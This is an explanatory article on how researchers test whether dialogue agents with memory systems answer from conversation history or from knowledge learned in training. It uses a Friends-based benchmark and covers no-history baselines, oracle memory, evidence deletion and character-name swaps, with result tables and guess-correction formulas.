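# Testing whether dialogue agents answer from conversation history or from training data, using altered benchmark questions

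## Why a correct answer does not show that the agent used its memory

A dialogue agent is a language model that takes part in conversations and uses a record of earlier ones to answer questions. It might be a household assistant that a whole family talks to, or an agent that follows a company's group chat. The agent's conversation history is this record of the sessions it has observed by the time somebody asks a question. To measure how well an agent uses its history, researchers run it through a long series of conversations, ask questions about them and count the correct answers.

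The number of correct answers is fairly easy to interpret when the conversations are private or newly written. It is harder to interpret when they come from a well-known work, because the language model may have learned the same facts in training. To separate the two sources, researchers alter benchmark questions by changing the names, facts or answer options so that the conversation history and the training data no longer lead to the same answer.

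*GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), called DialSim until 2026, consists of scripts from three American sitcoms, *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and questions about them. The agent takes the part of one character (Ross in *Friends*) and goes through that character's scenes from five seasons in order, answering one question in each scene about what has happened so far. The *Friends* portion has 788 sessions and about 335,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Scripts provide long, human-written conversations among the same few people without the privacy problems of real chat logs. However, *Friends* is probably in the training data of almost every large language model.

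### From stored sessions to an answer

The software that stores the history and hands selected parts of it to the model is the memory system. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, break the path from history to answer into three stages:

- Construction turns the history $H$ into a collection of retrieval units, $M = C(H)$. A unit can be a single turn of the conversation in its original words, or a summary or extracted fact that a language model wrote about it.
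- Retrieval searches the collection for units that bear on the question $q$ and returns a selection, $U = P(q, M)$.
- In the answering stage a language model $G$ reads the question together with the selected units, up to a limit $b$ on their number or length, and produces the answer, $\hat{a} = G(q, U; b)$.

For the question "Who is Rachel's boyfriend?", a keyword retriever such as BM25 ranks the stored passages by the words they share with the question, so passages that contain "Rachel" and "boyfriend" rank highest. An embedding retriever converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. It has a better chance of finding a scene in which Ross and Rachel plan a date but nobody says "boyfriend". The amount of text that reaches the model varies a lot. *Memory Makes the Difference*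 (2026) stores every turn as its own unit and retrieves the 100 most similar ones, or roughly 32,000 tokens on one benchmark where turns average 317 tokens.

Giving a model the entire history can work badly. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chats between users and assistants, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested answered 22.2% correctly when it received the raw history, capped at 100,000 tokens. It answered 78.0% correctly when a good retriever picked out ten turns, and 63.2% with a weaker retriever and the same stored turns. The choice of what to retrieve therefore affects the score a great deal, and it is a large part of what a memory benchmark is meant to measure. Neither a long context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) nor a search function alone is a substitute for memory. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) reserve the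 word "memory" for systems that also decide what to store, when to update it and what to delete.

The formula for the answering stage lists the question and the retrieved units as inputs. But $G$ is a trained model, so every answer also depends on its parametric knowledge, the information it learned in training and holds in its weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, lists three places where a language model can hold information: the weights, the context window and an external store. A tester has full control over the external store and can read it or delete a session from it. The weights are much harder to inspect or edit, as Han and colleagues point out, and a tester can't simply remove what they hold about *Friends* before the test.

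### Two sources for one answer

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its source material or questions are in a model's training data. For popular television, the circumstantial evidence of this is strong. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) reports that The Atlantic found AI developers had trained models on the subtitles of more than 138,000 films and TV episodes. The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* says that about 85,000 of these were TV episodes, including at least 616 of *The Simpsons* and 170 of *Seinfeld*, and that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that used the data set. Models can sometimes reproduce material from their training data, though its presence there does not prove that they can. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial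 models on fourteen books. In most cases, the models produced near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, then often drifted from the original.

Kim and colleagues gave a small demonstration with *Friends* itself in 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did no web browsing, for the plots of two episodes identified only by season and number. For season 2, episode 7, it gave the right title, "The One Where Ross Finds Out", and described Rachel's date with a man named Michael, her drunken message on Ross's answering machine, Ross's relationship with Julie, and the kiss. For season 3, episode 14, it again gave the right title and described Phoebe's former singing partner Leslie, the quarrel over the song "Smelly Cat", and Chandler's girlfriend, whose artificial leg Joey had once thrown into a fire.

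Kim and colleagues call these descriptions accurate, but both get the plot wrong. In the first, Chandler tries to quit smoking with a hypnosis tape made for women, which happens in season 3, episode 18. In the episode they asked about, Chandler has put on weight and Monica becomes his personal trainer. In the second, Ross and Rachel fight over a list in which Ross compared her with Julie, and then visit a planetarium. The fight is from season 2, episode 8. In the actual episode, Ross goes with Rachel to a fashion seminar and falls asleep.

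Two episodes and one model, since superseded, are weak evidence about language models in general. Still, the true parts of those summaries would be enough for an agent to answer a fair number of quiz questions correctly without any conversation history. The errors are mostly real events from the show placed in the wrong episode, so an agent that relied on this sort of recall would sometimes give a wrong answer that came from training data. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the agent answered without using its training data.

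To prevent this, the prompt in the 2024 version of the benchmark told the model to rely solely on the retrieved history and to choose option (E), "I don't know", if the history was insufficient. But the model may not follow that instruction. If the retriever misses every scene about Rachel's love life and the model picks "Ross" anyway, the answer is marked correct and the memory system gets credit, even though it contributed nothing.

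Counting answers that the model knew from training makes systems look better than they are and shrinks the measured differences between them. For example, one retriever might find the evidence for 60% of a benchmark's questions and a better one for 75%. If the model always answers correctly when it has the evidence, and answers 40% of the remaining questions correctly from training, the systems score 76% and 85%. The 15-point difference in retrieval becomes a 9-point difference in scores.

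### What a model may have memorised

Most obviously, a model may already know facts from the source material, such as that Ross dates Rachel or that Joey threw a leg into a fire. It can learn these from scripts, episode summaries or fan discussions without seeing the benchmark, so removing the test questions from the training data does not help much. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues this about benchmarks in general: paraphrases, discussion records and fragments of solutions can still lead to the right answer after the exact questions are gone. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a language model to compare each multiple-choice question with texts that might contain it, and has a separate label, "partial match", for texts that do not include the question but contain enough information to work out the answer.

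A model may also have memorised the benchmark's own questions and answers. Kim and colleagues took some of their questions, along with the answer choices, from FunTrivia, a public quiz website, so those items were online before the benchmark existed. They generated the rest from a table of dated relationships, such as [Rachel, boyfriend, Ross, 1994-08-08]. Those questions were new at the time, but the data set is now public and later models may have trained on it. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, ranks exposure to questions together with their answers as the most severe level of contamination, though relatively easy to detect and prevent. Exposure to derivative content, such as a plot summary, is less severe but harder to detect.

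The usual method for detecting benchmark items in training data can miss reworded questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts a text into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looks each one up in a large body of web text. An item counts as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur there, and as dirty if at least 80% do. The search covers the questions in question-answering benchmarks and the passages in reading tasks. A benchmark like GroupChat-Bench would need both, and the search could still miss a good deal because Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question in the voice of a character. For Joey, "How did Rachel buy her new boots?" became "Hey, how did Rachel manage to snag those killer boots, huh?" The new wording could pass as clean even if the tested model had trained on the original quiz item and its answer.

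Some answers are also likely whatever the show. A model that has never come across *Friends* can still guess that somebody bought boots with a credit card, or that a character's roommate is another of the main characters. It can also benefit from test writers' habits, for example if the longest option is usually the right one. The 2024 survey includes metadata and the distribution of correct answers among the things a model can pick up in this way. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that for GPT-2 Large, an early and small model, training on text from the same domain as the test often helped as much as training on the test data itself. This may not hold for today's far larger models.

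These ways of answering correctly without the conversation history are worth distinguishing because an alteration can disable one and leave the others intact. If the researchers give Ross a new name, the fact "Ross dates Rachel" no longer helps the agent. The agent can still guess about the credit card, and it can still use a memorised answer letter if the options stay in the same order.

### Reading the answer to an altered question

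Suppose researchers swap two names throughout the *Friends* script, so that every "Ross" becomes "Joey" and vice versa. Ross is Rachel's boyfriend in the real script, but the agent observes only the altered one, in which her boyfriend is Joey. The researchers then ask the agent who Rachel's boyfriend is, at a point in the story when the history contains the answer.

| Answer | With the real script, it points to | With the names exchanged, it points to |
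|---|---|---|
| "Ross" | the history or training data | training data |
| "Joey" | confusion | the history |
| "I don't know" | failed retrieval | failed retrieval |
| any other name | confusion | confusion |

Exchanging the names changes only the first two rows, which are the ones it is meant to change. With the real script, "Ross" is correct whether the agent took it from the conversation history or from its training data. After the exchange, the two sources give different names, and only the one from the history is scored as correct.

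The table gives the most likely interpretation of each answer, but a single answer can be misleading. With five options, a random guess will be "Joey" one time in five. "I don't know" may mean that the retriever missed the right scene, or that the memory system dropped the fact when it summarized the scene during the construction stage. Zhou and colleagues found both failures among the six memory systems they tested. The model may also have received the scene but been too cautious to answer.

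The "Any other name" row is the hardest to interpret. Rachel has other boyfriends in the show, including Paolo and Tommy. An agent that answers "Paolo" may have retrieved an old scene and overlooked its date, or it may have recalled the show from training and got the date wrong, much as GPT-4o did when it placed the hypnosis tape in the wrong season. Kim and colleagues used a character's past and future partners as wrong options, so that an answer that is right for another date is marked wrong. The score does not show where such an answer came from. For these reasons, researchers ask an agent many altered questions and look at how its answers are distributed.

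Exchanging names is one of several ways to make the history and the training data part company. The main controls differ in what they change:

- Researchers can withhold the conversation history and ask the same questions, which leaves the model with only its parametric knowledge, the wording of the question and luck.
- They can give the characters new names or swap the existing ones while the plot stays as it was, and in GroupChat-Bench swapped names cost the memory systems between one and three points compared with new names.
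- They can plant a fact in the supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training, and see which of the two it repeats.
- They can replace every familiar person, place and organisation with an invented one, so that training offers no ready-made answer.
- They can leave the history alone and shuffle or rewrite the answer options, so that a memorised letter or phrase no longer earns the mark.
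- They can ask about something that happens in the show but outside the scenes the agent has observed, where the right reply is "I don't know" and a true fact about the show counts as a mistake.

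## Asking the questions without the conversation history

The simplest control is to ask the questions without the conversation history. Researchers call the resulting score the no-history baseline. In the opposite control, called oracle memory, they give the model the exact evidence for each question so that retrieval cannot fail. An agent with a real memory system should score somewhere between these two controls.

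Kim and colleagues ran both conditions on GroupChat-Bench in 2026 with Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, three fairly small open-weight models. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The characters already had new names in these runs, to make knowledge of the shows less useful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Show | Model | No history | Best memory system | Oracle: evidence sessions | Oracle: sessions and relationship table |
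|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | Qwen3.5 | 21.4 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 96.7 |
| *Friends* | Gemma 4 | 28.7 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 96.8 |
| *Friends* | GPT-OSS | 24.6 | 64.8 | 77.5 | 93.2 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | Qwen3.5 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 95.5 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | Gemma 4 | 27.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 95.1 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | GPT-OSS | 29.6 | 70.3 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| *The Office* | Qwen3.5 | 28.2 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 91.8 |
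| *The Office* | Gemma 4 | 32.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 92.9 |
| *The Office* | GPT-OSS | 30.3 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 91.0 |

Without any history, the models scored between 21.4% and 32.3%. Luck could explain the lowest score, Qwen3.5's on *Friends*, which is 1.4 points above chance over 2,364 questions, but the other eight scores are too high to be luck.

Memory of the plot may explain part of this result, because the plot is still recognizable with the names changed. One question is "Who was the made-up childhood friend John used to talk about?" John is the new name for Joey, and the answer is Maurice. A model that remembers the trivia game in which Joey's imaginary friend comes up can answer without knowing who John is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that models do this.

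*The Office* has the highest no-history score for all three models, but also the lowest score with full oracle memory, so its questions are not simply easier. The models may know that show better, or its wrong options may be easier to rule out. The baseline can't separate these explanations.

The two oracle columns differ by 7 to 20 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that models have trouble interpreting raw group dialogue, even when it contains the answer. But about half of the test questions were built from the table of dated relationships, so a model given the relevant part of the table can read the answer directly, and the top scores are a generous upper bound. Kim and colleagues also attribute the gap of roughly 20 points between the memory systems and these top scores mainly to retrieval. That is plausible for GPT-OSS, which scores well below its evidence-sessions result even with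 its best memory system. For Qwen3.5 on *Friends*, the best memory system already matches the evidence-sessions result, so better retrieval of scenes might not help much.

### Correcting for guesses

A score of 32.3% doesn't mean that the model knew a third of the answers, because it would have got a fifth of them right by guessing. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the five options on the rest. Its score $s$ is then

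$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{5s-1}{4}.$$

For Gemma 4 on *The Office*, $k$ is about 15%. For Qwen3.5 on *Friends*, it is under 2%.

The correction assumes that a guess is right one time in five. A skewed answer key would make that assumption wrong. If (B) were correct 30% of the time, a model that always chose (B) would score 30% without any knowledge of the show. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the key. Across their three sets of *Friends* questions, each letter is the correct answer either 472 or 474 times, and the keys for the other two shows are about as even.

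Option (E) needs more care. It is always "I don't know", and it is correct for the 20% of questions that the agent's observed history cannot answer. A model with no history in front of it might choose this option very often. Say it does so on a share $d$ of the questions it doesn't know, and otherwise guesses among the other four options. It is then right on $(1-d)/4$ of the answerable questions and on $d$ of the unanswerable ones. Its overall score on questions it doesn't know is

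$$0.8 \times \frac{1-d}{4} + 0.2 \times d = 0.2.$$

The $d$ cancels out, so a model scores 20% on these questions no matter how often it says "I don't know". That habit alone therefore does not distort the correction.

A model that knows the show can lose points on unanswerable questions. If a question concerns a scene that Ross wasn't in, the true answer counts as wrong and "I don't know" counts as right. Suppose the model knows the same share $k$ of answerable and unanswerable questions, and always picks the true answer when it knows it. Then its score is $s = 0.8k + 0.2(1-k) = 0.2 + 0.6k$. A score of 32.3% implies that $k$ is about 20%, so the usual estimate of 15% would be somewhat low.

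There are other ways for the estimate to go wrong:

- The model might say "I don't know" more often on the unanswerable questions, if something in their wording gives them away. A model that knew nothing but declined 70% of the unanswerable questions and 40% of the others would score 26%.
- The model might be good at eliminating options. One that knew no answers but could always narrow five options down to about three would score roughly 32%, the same as Gemma 4 on *The Office*. A test that shows the model only the options can detect some of this.
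- The model might know the answer and decline anyway, because it has no conversation to base it on. If it did this every time, it would score exactly 20% however well it knew the show.

The last possibility matters for Qwen3.5, whose score on *Friends* is close to chance. It may have retained little about the show from training, or it may avoid guessing. Counting its "I don't know" answers would help show which, and a second run with an instruction to give a best guess would help more. Prompts vary in whether they discourage "I don't know" answers. The one that Kim and colleagues used for the memory system Mem0 includes an instruction not to choose (E) "too readily", but the one for the memory system HippoRAG 2 does not.

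### No-history scores on other benchmarks

Lucky guesses are much rarer with open-ended questions, so the baseline is easier to interpret. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on synthetic conversations based on patterns from real users' chats. The model answered none of 511 factual questions correctly without long-term memory or recent dialogue, and 96.7% when given the relevant memories. This is roughly the result to expect from a model that had no chance to learn the facts in training.

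Their second test gave less clear results. It checked whether a reply used shared history when nobody asked about it, for example by keeping a distance that the user had once requested. With no memory, the model passed 8.7% of 310 cases, presumably because a sensible reply sometimes happens to fit the history. It passed only 50.7% when given the right memories (oracle memory). Jia and colleagues' own memory system, which also gives the model an interpretation of the user's needs, reached 59.0%. Oracle memory guarantees that the evidence is present, but it is not always an upper limit, because a system that presents the evidence more helpfully can do better.

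The questions in *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) are about records of agents working on websites rather than conversations, but it is still a useful comparison because models know the public versions of the software involved. In a pilot without the records, models were told to answer "UNKNOWN" rather than guess, and the best model scored 14.1%. Discouraging guesses makes correct answers stronger evidence of knowledge, though it may also hide things that a model partly remembers.

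For LoCoMo, a popular benchmark of long conversations between two people, and for LongMemEval-S, published tables do contain rows labelled "no memory". These can be misleading. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, report the following for two small Qwen3 models, with F1 as a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer:

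| Model, "no memory" | LoCoMo F1 | LoCoMo exact match | LongMemEval-S F1 | LongMemEval-S exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 8.3% | 5.3 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 3.1% | 3.5 | 0% |

This baseline removes the memory system but keeps the current working context, so neither row can be used to estimate how much of LoCoMo or LongMemEval-S the models learned in training. Ren and colleagues report that it used more computer memory than any other method because the raw text kept growing during the run. The history was therefore not truly absent. On LoCoMo, the smaller model's F1 in this condition was higher than with a memory system that summarised the conversation (20.7). The near-zero scores on LongMemEval-S may show only that a small model performs poorly on very long text.

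*The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about LoCoMo. It compares four ways of compressing LoCoMo's conversations from an average of about 16,000 tokens to roughly 4,000. One method, truncation, mostly keeps the most recent text. Two others score each part of the conversation for importance and summarise the middling parts. On questions about specific facts, truncation scored 17% and the better summarising method 49%. On the "open-domain" questions, which call for common-sense inference, all four methods scored between 32% and 43%, and the confidence intervals overlapped for every pair.

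Kyrkewood suggests that these questions depend heavily on what the model already knows. The pattern of results fits this explanation, but the intervals are nearly 20 points wide, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Truncation also leaves the model about a quarter of the conversation. Kyrkewood ran the complete history on only two of the ten conversations, so the result compares compressed histories with truncated ones and doesn't establish that the full history is useless. Asking the same questions with no history would be a more direct test and would take little compute.

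Some researchers use the baseline to choose the questions. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) built 600 office tasks for *DolphinBench* that depend on something a user said earlier. In one, the user asks the agent to order a small latte without naming the café, which they had mentioned in a chat in January. The researchers tested the same model on each task twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. They revised or dropped the task unless the model succeeded both times with the messages and failed both times without them.

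Two failures are a fairly weak guarantee that a task requires the history. If the model gets a task right 30% of the time without the history, it will still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The filter also relies on a single model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and a different one may know or guess more. This probably matters little for invented users, but for a TV show, researchers would need to repeat the check with every new model they test.

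### What else changes when the history is gone

Subtracting the no-history score from the score with the history measures more than the contribution of memory. The two prompts differ in length and layout as well as in information, and models react to both length and layout.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark that uses real long-term conversations, gives the model the three most recent messages under the heading "Recent conversation" in one condition. In the oracle condition, it gives the model the messages relevant to its reply under the heading "Relevant memories". In a matched comparison, changing only the heading changed how often the model used the supplied memories by 10 to 14 points. Part of any difference between these two conditions could therefore come from the heading rather than the messages.

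*Memory Makes the Difference* looked more closely at how retrieved text affects answers, sorting retrieved memories into five roles. Answer memories contain the information asked for, clarifying memories identify the person or event in question, and enriching memories add useful detail. Distracting memories look relevant but mislead, and irrelevant memories are off-topic. Using two sets of long conversations, the researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with each type of memory against its answers with no retrieved memory. They measured the improvement rate, which is the share of changed scores that went up. A rate of 0.5 means that as many scores rose as fell.

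With all five types present, the improvement rate for answer accuracy was 0.96 on one data set and 0.97 on the other. With irrelevant memories alone, it was 0.50 and 0.51, so they made no difference on balance, but the model still often used them in its reply. When the amount of retrieved material reflected in the answer changed, it increased in 86% of cases on the first data set and 72% on the second. Accuracy about general world knowledge mostly got worse, with improvement rates of 0.26 and 0.09. The researchers attribute this to the model making more specific claims when given text, some of which are false.

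These rates leave out every question whose score stayed the same, so a rate of 0.96 could describe many questions or a handful, and some of the study's comparisons rest on very few. Language models also scored the answers and sorted the memories into types, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even so, the echoing is a problem for anyone who treats a mention of the history as proof that the agent used it, because an answer can repeat something from the supplied text while its correct part comes from training.

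A fairer baseline would keep the heading, layout and approximate length of the conversation history, but fill it with sessions unrelated to the question. The model would then receive about as much text, with only the evidence missing.

### Deleting only the evidence

In evidence deletion, researchers remove the sessions that contain the answer and leave the rest of the history in place. The oracle version of LongMemEval-S does the reverse. According to *MoM* (2026), each question comes with 47.7 sessions on average, and the oracle version keeps only the 1.9 that hold evidence. Evidence deletion would keep the other 46 or so.

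Researchers have to delete the evidence before the memory system processes the history. If the system has already turned a scene into the note "Rachel is dating Ross", deleting the scene doesn't remove the note. So they must remove the evidence from the history $H$ and then rebuild the memory $M = C(H)$. Rebuilding it separately for every question can take a lot of computation.

Researchers also have to find all of the evidence, which can be spread across many sessions. In *MemCut* (2026), a study of whether agents can be made to forget a secret, the clues to each secret are scattered over eight sessions on average. No single clue gives the secret away, but models worked out 96% to 99% of the secrets from the clues together. The models recovered none after the researchers removed the annotated clues and the original disclosure, and none from the question and options alone. The researchers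 had listed the smallest sets of clues that were enough to reveal each secret, so they could check that a deletion had removed at least one clue from every set.

The results are harder to interpret when only part of the history is deleted. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), which trains models to manage their memories, deleting the one stored entry linked to a question's evidence changed the answer in 68% of cases. In the other 32%, the model may have known or guessed the answer, or it may have found the fact in another entry, because the researchers left the other entries in place even when the answer had cited them.

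*UTILMEM* (2026) filters questions by partial deletion. It removed about half of the evidence sessions in two random steps and kept a question only if two judge models agreed that the answer got worse each time. This shows that the answers to the kept questions depend on the supplied evidence, at least on the sessions that happened to be removed. It doesn't test what the model would say with no evidence left.

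GroupChat-Bench would suit a full deletion test fairly well. For each fan-quiz question, Kim and colleagues recorded which scenes contain the evidence and whether one scene is enough to answer it. A question about how Rachel paid for her boots might require deleting only one scene. "Who is Rachel's boyfriend?" would be much harder to test because dozens of scenes make the answer obvious. If the model still answered correctly more often than chance after a thorough deletion, training would be the likely source of its answers.

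### Being able to answer and relying on it

All of these tests measure what a model can answer without the conversation history, so they don't show what it relies on when the history is available. A model that has learned from training data that Ross dates Rachel gets the same no-history score whether it would use the scene or its training to answer when given the history.

Even if training matters only when retrieval fails, the baseline is consistent with a wide range of values for how much training adds to the score. Suppose a retriever finds the evidence for 75% of the questions, the model always answers correctly when it has the evidence, and it can answer 15% of the questions from training alone. Training adds nothing to the score if the retriever finds the evidence for all of that 15%, 15 points if it finds the evidence for none of them, and about 4 points if retrieval success is unrelated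 to whether the model can answer from training.

The baseline may also miss knowledge that a model recalls only when it has the history. A question about "John" and a childhood friend contains few clues to its source. But GroupChat-Mem, the memory system that Kim and colleagues developed, supplies 40 retrieved sessions with each question, and after reading a few of them a model might well recognise *Friends* despite the changed names. It could then recall facts that it failed to produce from the question alone. So 15% is not a safe upper limit on how much the model draws from training when it has the history.

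Comparing the two runs question by question helps somewhat. If a model repeatedly fails a question without the history but answers it correctly with the history, the history probably made the difference, either by supplying the answer or by helping the model recall the show. If the model answers correctly in both runs, we can't tell from them whether it used the history or its training data when it had both.

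## Renaming and swapping the people in the conversation

To find out whether an agent relies on the conversation history or its training data when it has both, researchers have to give it a history that no longer matches the training data. Changing the characters' names is the easiest way to do this, because the plot stays the same and nobody has to write new conversations or questions.

Most of the evidence for dialogue agents comes from Kim and colleagues, who have tested name changes since they released DialSim in June 2024. The changes lowered the agents' scores by up to 11 points in 2024 and by much less in 2026. Some of the drop probably occurred because the agents had relied on knowledge of the shows, but it is hard to say how much, because changing names also affects a script in other ways.

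### How the benchmark makes its questions

Each show's five seasons total about 350,000 tokens. In the first release, *Friends* had 785 sessions, *The Big Bang Theory* had 805, and *The Office*, which has much shorter scenes, had 2,338.

Many of the questions depend on dates, which sitcom scripts rarely give. Kim and colleagues looked for clues such as Valentine's Day or a remark that a couple had broken up two days earlier. They also watched the episodes to see when the characters changed clothes. They worked out a date for every scene from these clues and the day each episode was broadcast.

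For the fan-quiz questions, GPT-4 judged whether each question could be answered from its episode alone and picked out the scenes with the evidence, and the researchers corrected its choices. A question counts as answerable only after the agent's character has been in all of those scenes. If the character has been in none of them, the question counts as unanswerable. The researchers dropped cases where the character had been in only some of them.

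The other questions come from a graph of relationships labelled by date. GPT-4 extracted candidate facts, such as [Monica, brother, Ross], and the researchers chose which to keep. The facts cover 32 kinds of relation, including roommate, boss, job and pet. Templates turn these facts into questions. A one-hop question needs a single fact, such as who Chandler's roommate was on a given date. A two-hop question needs two facts. For example, it might ask who, in October 1996, was dating the person who had been Monica's roommate in September 1994.

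Two-hop questions were very hard for the models of the time. With its best memory setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 66.7% of one-hop questions correctly but only 13.5% of two-hop questions, which is worse than random guessing. Even when given the evidence sessions, it answered only 28.5% of the two-hop questions correctly.

An average *Friends* session had about 1,200 possible questions in the first release, and the simulator drew one of them. It took 30% of its questions from the fan quizzes.

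A name change should affect relationship questions more than quiz questions. A relationship question contains little more than a name, a relation and a date, so a model that doesn't recognise the name has little other information to use. A quiz question describes an event, which may be enough for the model to recognise the episode.

### Joey becomes John, or Joey becomes Monica

In *Friends*, Joey is an actor and Monica is a chef. When the question is "What is Joey's job?" and the original names are kept, a model can answer "actor" from either the conversation history or its training data.

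In the new-names setting, every character gets a name that doesn't occur in the show. Joey becomes John in both the script and the question. John still goes to auditions, so the answer is still "actor", but the model can't directly apply what it learned about Joey in training. Unless it recognises the story, it has to find the answer in the conversation history.

In the swapped-names setting, Joey and Monica exchange names, so the question about the actor becomes "What is Monica's job?" The correct answer from the history is still "actor", but the training data now suggest "chef". A model that relies on what it learned about the show in training does worse here than one that was not trained on it.

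Either test works only if names are replaced consistently in the speaker labels, the dialogue, the questions, the answer options and the prompt that tells the model which character it is playing. Nicknames are easy to miss. If "Phoebe" gets a new name but her friends still call her "Pheebs", the agent sees one person under two names, and the nickname strongly hints at the show.

Swapping also doesn't create a conflict for every question. It does for questions about jobs, roommates and partners, because both characters have them. But the question about Joey's imaginary childhood friend, Maurice, becomes one about Monica's. She has no such friend in the show, so a model that remembers Maurice might well choose him and be marked correct.

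### The DialSim results

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, since far better models have replaced all the models tested. The table shows the percentage of *Friends* questions each model answered correctly with its best memory set-up and no time limit.

| Model | Original names | New names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2 | 46.6 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 44.3 | 39.0 |
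| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.5 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 34.6 | 30.7 |

Every model did worse with new names and worse still with swapped names. Kim and colleagues concluded that the agents had probably been using their training as well as the dialogue. They thought swapped names lowered performance more because those names conflicted with what the models had learned in training, whereas new names were just new information.

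The general pattern is fairly convincing, but the individual numbers are uncertain. Mixtral's row is for keyword retrieval of whole sessions. Its three runs with new names had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the 2.3-point gap between new and swapped names could easily be due to chance. When the system stored summaries instead of whole sessions, Mixtral scored 2.5 points higher with swapped names than with new ones.

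Mistral's loss from new names also depends on the set-up. It lost half a point in the set-up shown in the table, but 4.9 points with the same keyword retriever and single utterances as the stored units. The table's row alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how much Mistral knew about *Friends*.

DialSim's main test gave the agent six seconds to answer, a limit based on the average pause between lines in an episode plus an allowance for slower hardware. Under that limit, Mixtral with keyword retrieval scored 26.2% with the original names, 23.6% with new names and 21.1% with swapped names. The loss from new names was 2.7 points, compared with 6.5 without the limit. Mixtral was slow, and late answers counted as wrong regardless of which names were used.

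Gemma-2B, a very small model, is a useful warning about null results. With the time limit, its scores across six retrieval set-ups were:

- 24.1% to 25.8% with the original names
- 24.3% to 28.4% with new names
- 23.0% to 26.1% with swapped names

The lack of a clear effect here doesn't show that Gemma-2B relied entirely on the history. Random guessing scores 20%, so the model could barely do the task. It had few correct answers to lose, and the test can't show where they came from.

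### Smaller effects in 2026

Kim and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on six memory systems, with new names as the standard condition. Restoring the original names raised scores by 1.2 to 4.3 points, and swapping the names lowered them by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

Effects of this size are close to the noise. With the 2,364 questions of the *Friends* portion, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points if accuracy is between 50% and 80% and the two conditions use different questions. Using the same questions in both conditions would reduce the error, but a change of 1.2 points in a single system would still be very little evidence of a real effect.

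The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect than their size. All six systems did better with the original names than with new ones, and all six did worse with swapped names. If name changes had no effect, six independent systems would all move in a predicted direction one time in 64. These systems answer questions about the same scripts, so their results are not independent and chance agreement is more likely than that. Still, name changes seem likely to have a small effect.

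One plausible reason for the decline since 2024 is that agents now find the answer in the conversation history more often, so they have less need to rely on what they learned about the show in training. The best set-up in the DialSim table answered less than half of the questions correctly, while the best systems of 2026 answer nearly 80% correctly on *Friends* with new names. The models are also different, so better retrieval may not be the whole explanation.

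Mem0 gained the most from the original names. This system uses a language model to turn each conversation into short factual sentences, such as "Rose is Emily's grandmother". A second step compares new sentences with the stored ones and adds, updates or deletes sentences as needed. The answering model receives only retrieved sentences, not the original dialogue.

The most obvious possible explanation is Mem0's instruction not to choose "I don't know" too readily, which is missing from the prompts that Kim and colleagues print for the other systems. A model instructed this way will use whatever information it has to pick a name, including its knowledge of five seasons of *Friends* if the names are original, but it is more likely to be guessing if they have been changed.

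Mem0's design could have the same effect. If the extraction step leaves out a detail, the answering model can't recover it from the dialogue and may fill the gap with knowledge from training. Knowledge of the show could also enter during extraction. A model that reads a scene with Ross and Rachel may write down that they used to date, even if nobody in the scene mentions it. The stored "memory" would then contain a fact from training, and an answer based on it would look like successful use of the history.

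Giving all six systems the same answer prompt would test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers could build the memory from the renamed script, restore the original names in the stored sentences, and then ask the questions. If Mem0's advantage disappeared, the extra knowledge must have entered while the system was writing its memory. Mem0's result may also be mostly chance, since one of six noisy results has to be the largest.

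### Misled by the show, or confused by the script?

Kim and colleagues interpret the drop in performance when names are swapped as a sign that remembered facts mislead the model.

Suppose first that a model uses its training only to fill gaps. It finds no useful evidence for a share $f$ of the answerable questions. For a share $k$ of those, its training supplies an answer from the show, and for the rest it guesses among five options. With new names, it guesses on all of them and is right one time in five. Compared with new names, the original names raise the score by $0.8fk$, because the answers from training are all correct, and swapped names lower it by $0.2fk$, because those answers are all wrong.

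So if training only fills gaps, original names should add about four times as many points as swapped names take away. With $f = 25\%$ and $k = 15\%$, original names would add 3 points and swapped names would take away 0.75.

The results don't fit this. In the DialSim table, GPT-4o-mini gained 2.6 points from the original names and lost 8.2 from swapping. In 2026, even the largest gain (4.3) is less than four times the smallest loss (1.2), so none of the six systems reached the expected ratio. Swapping the names lowers scores more than gap-filling can explain, at least on answerable questions.

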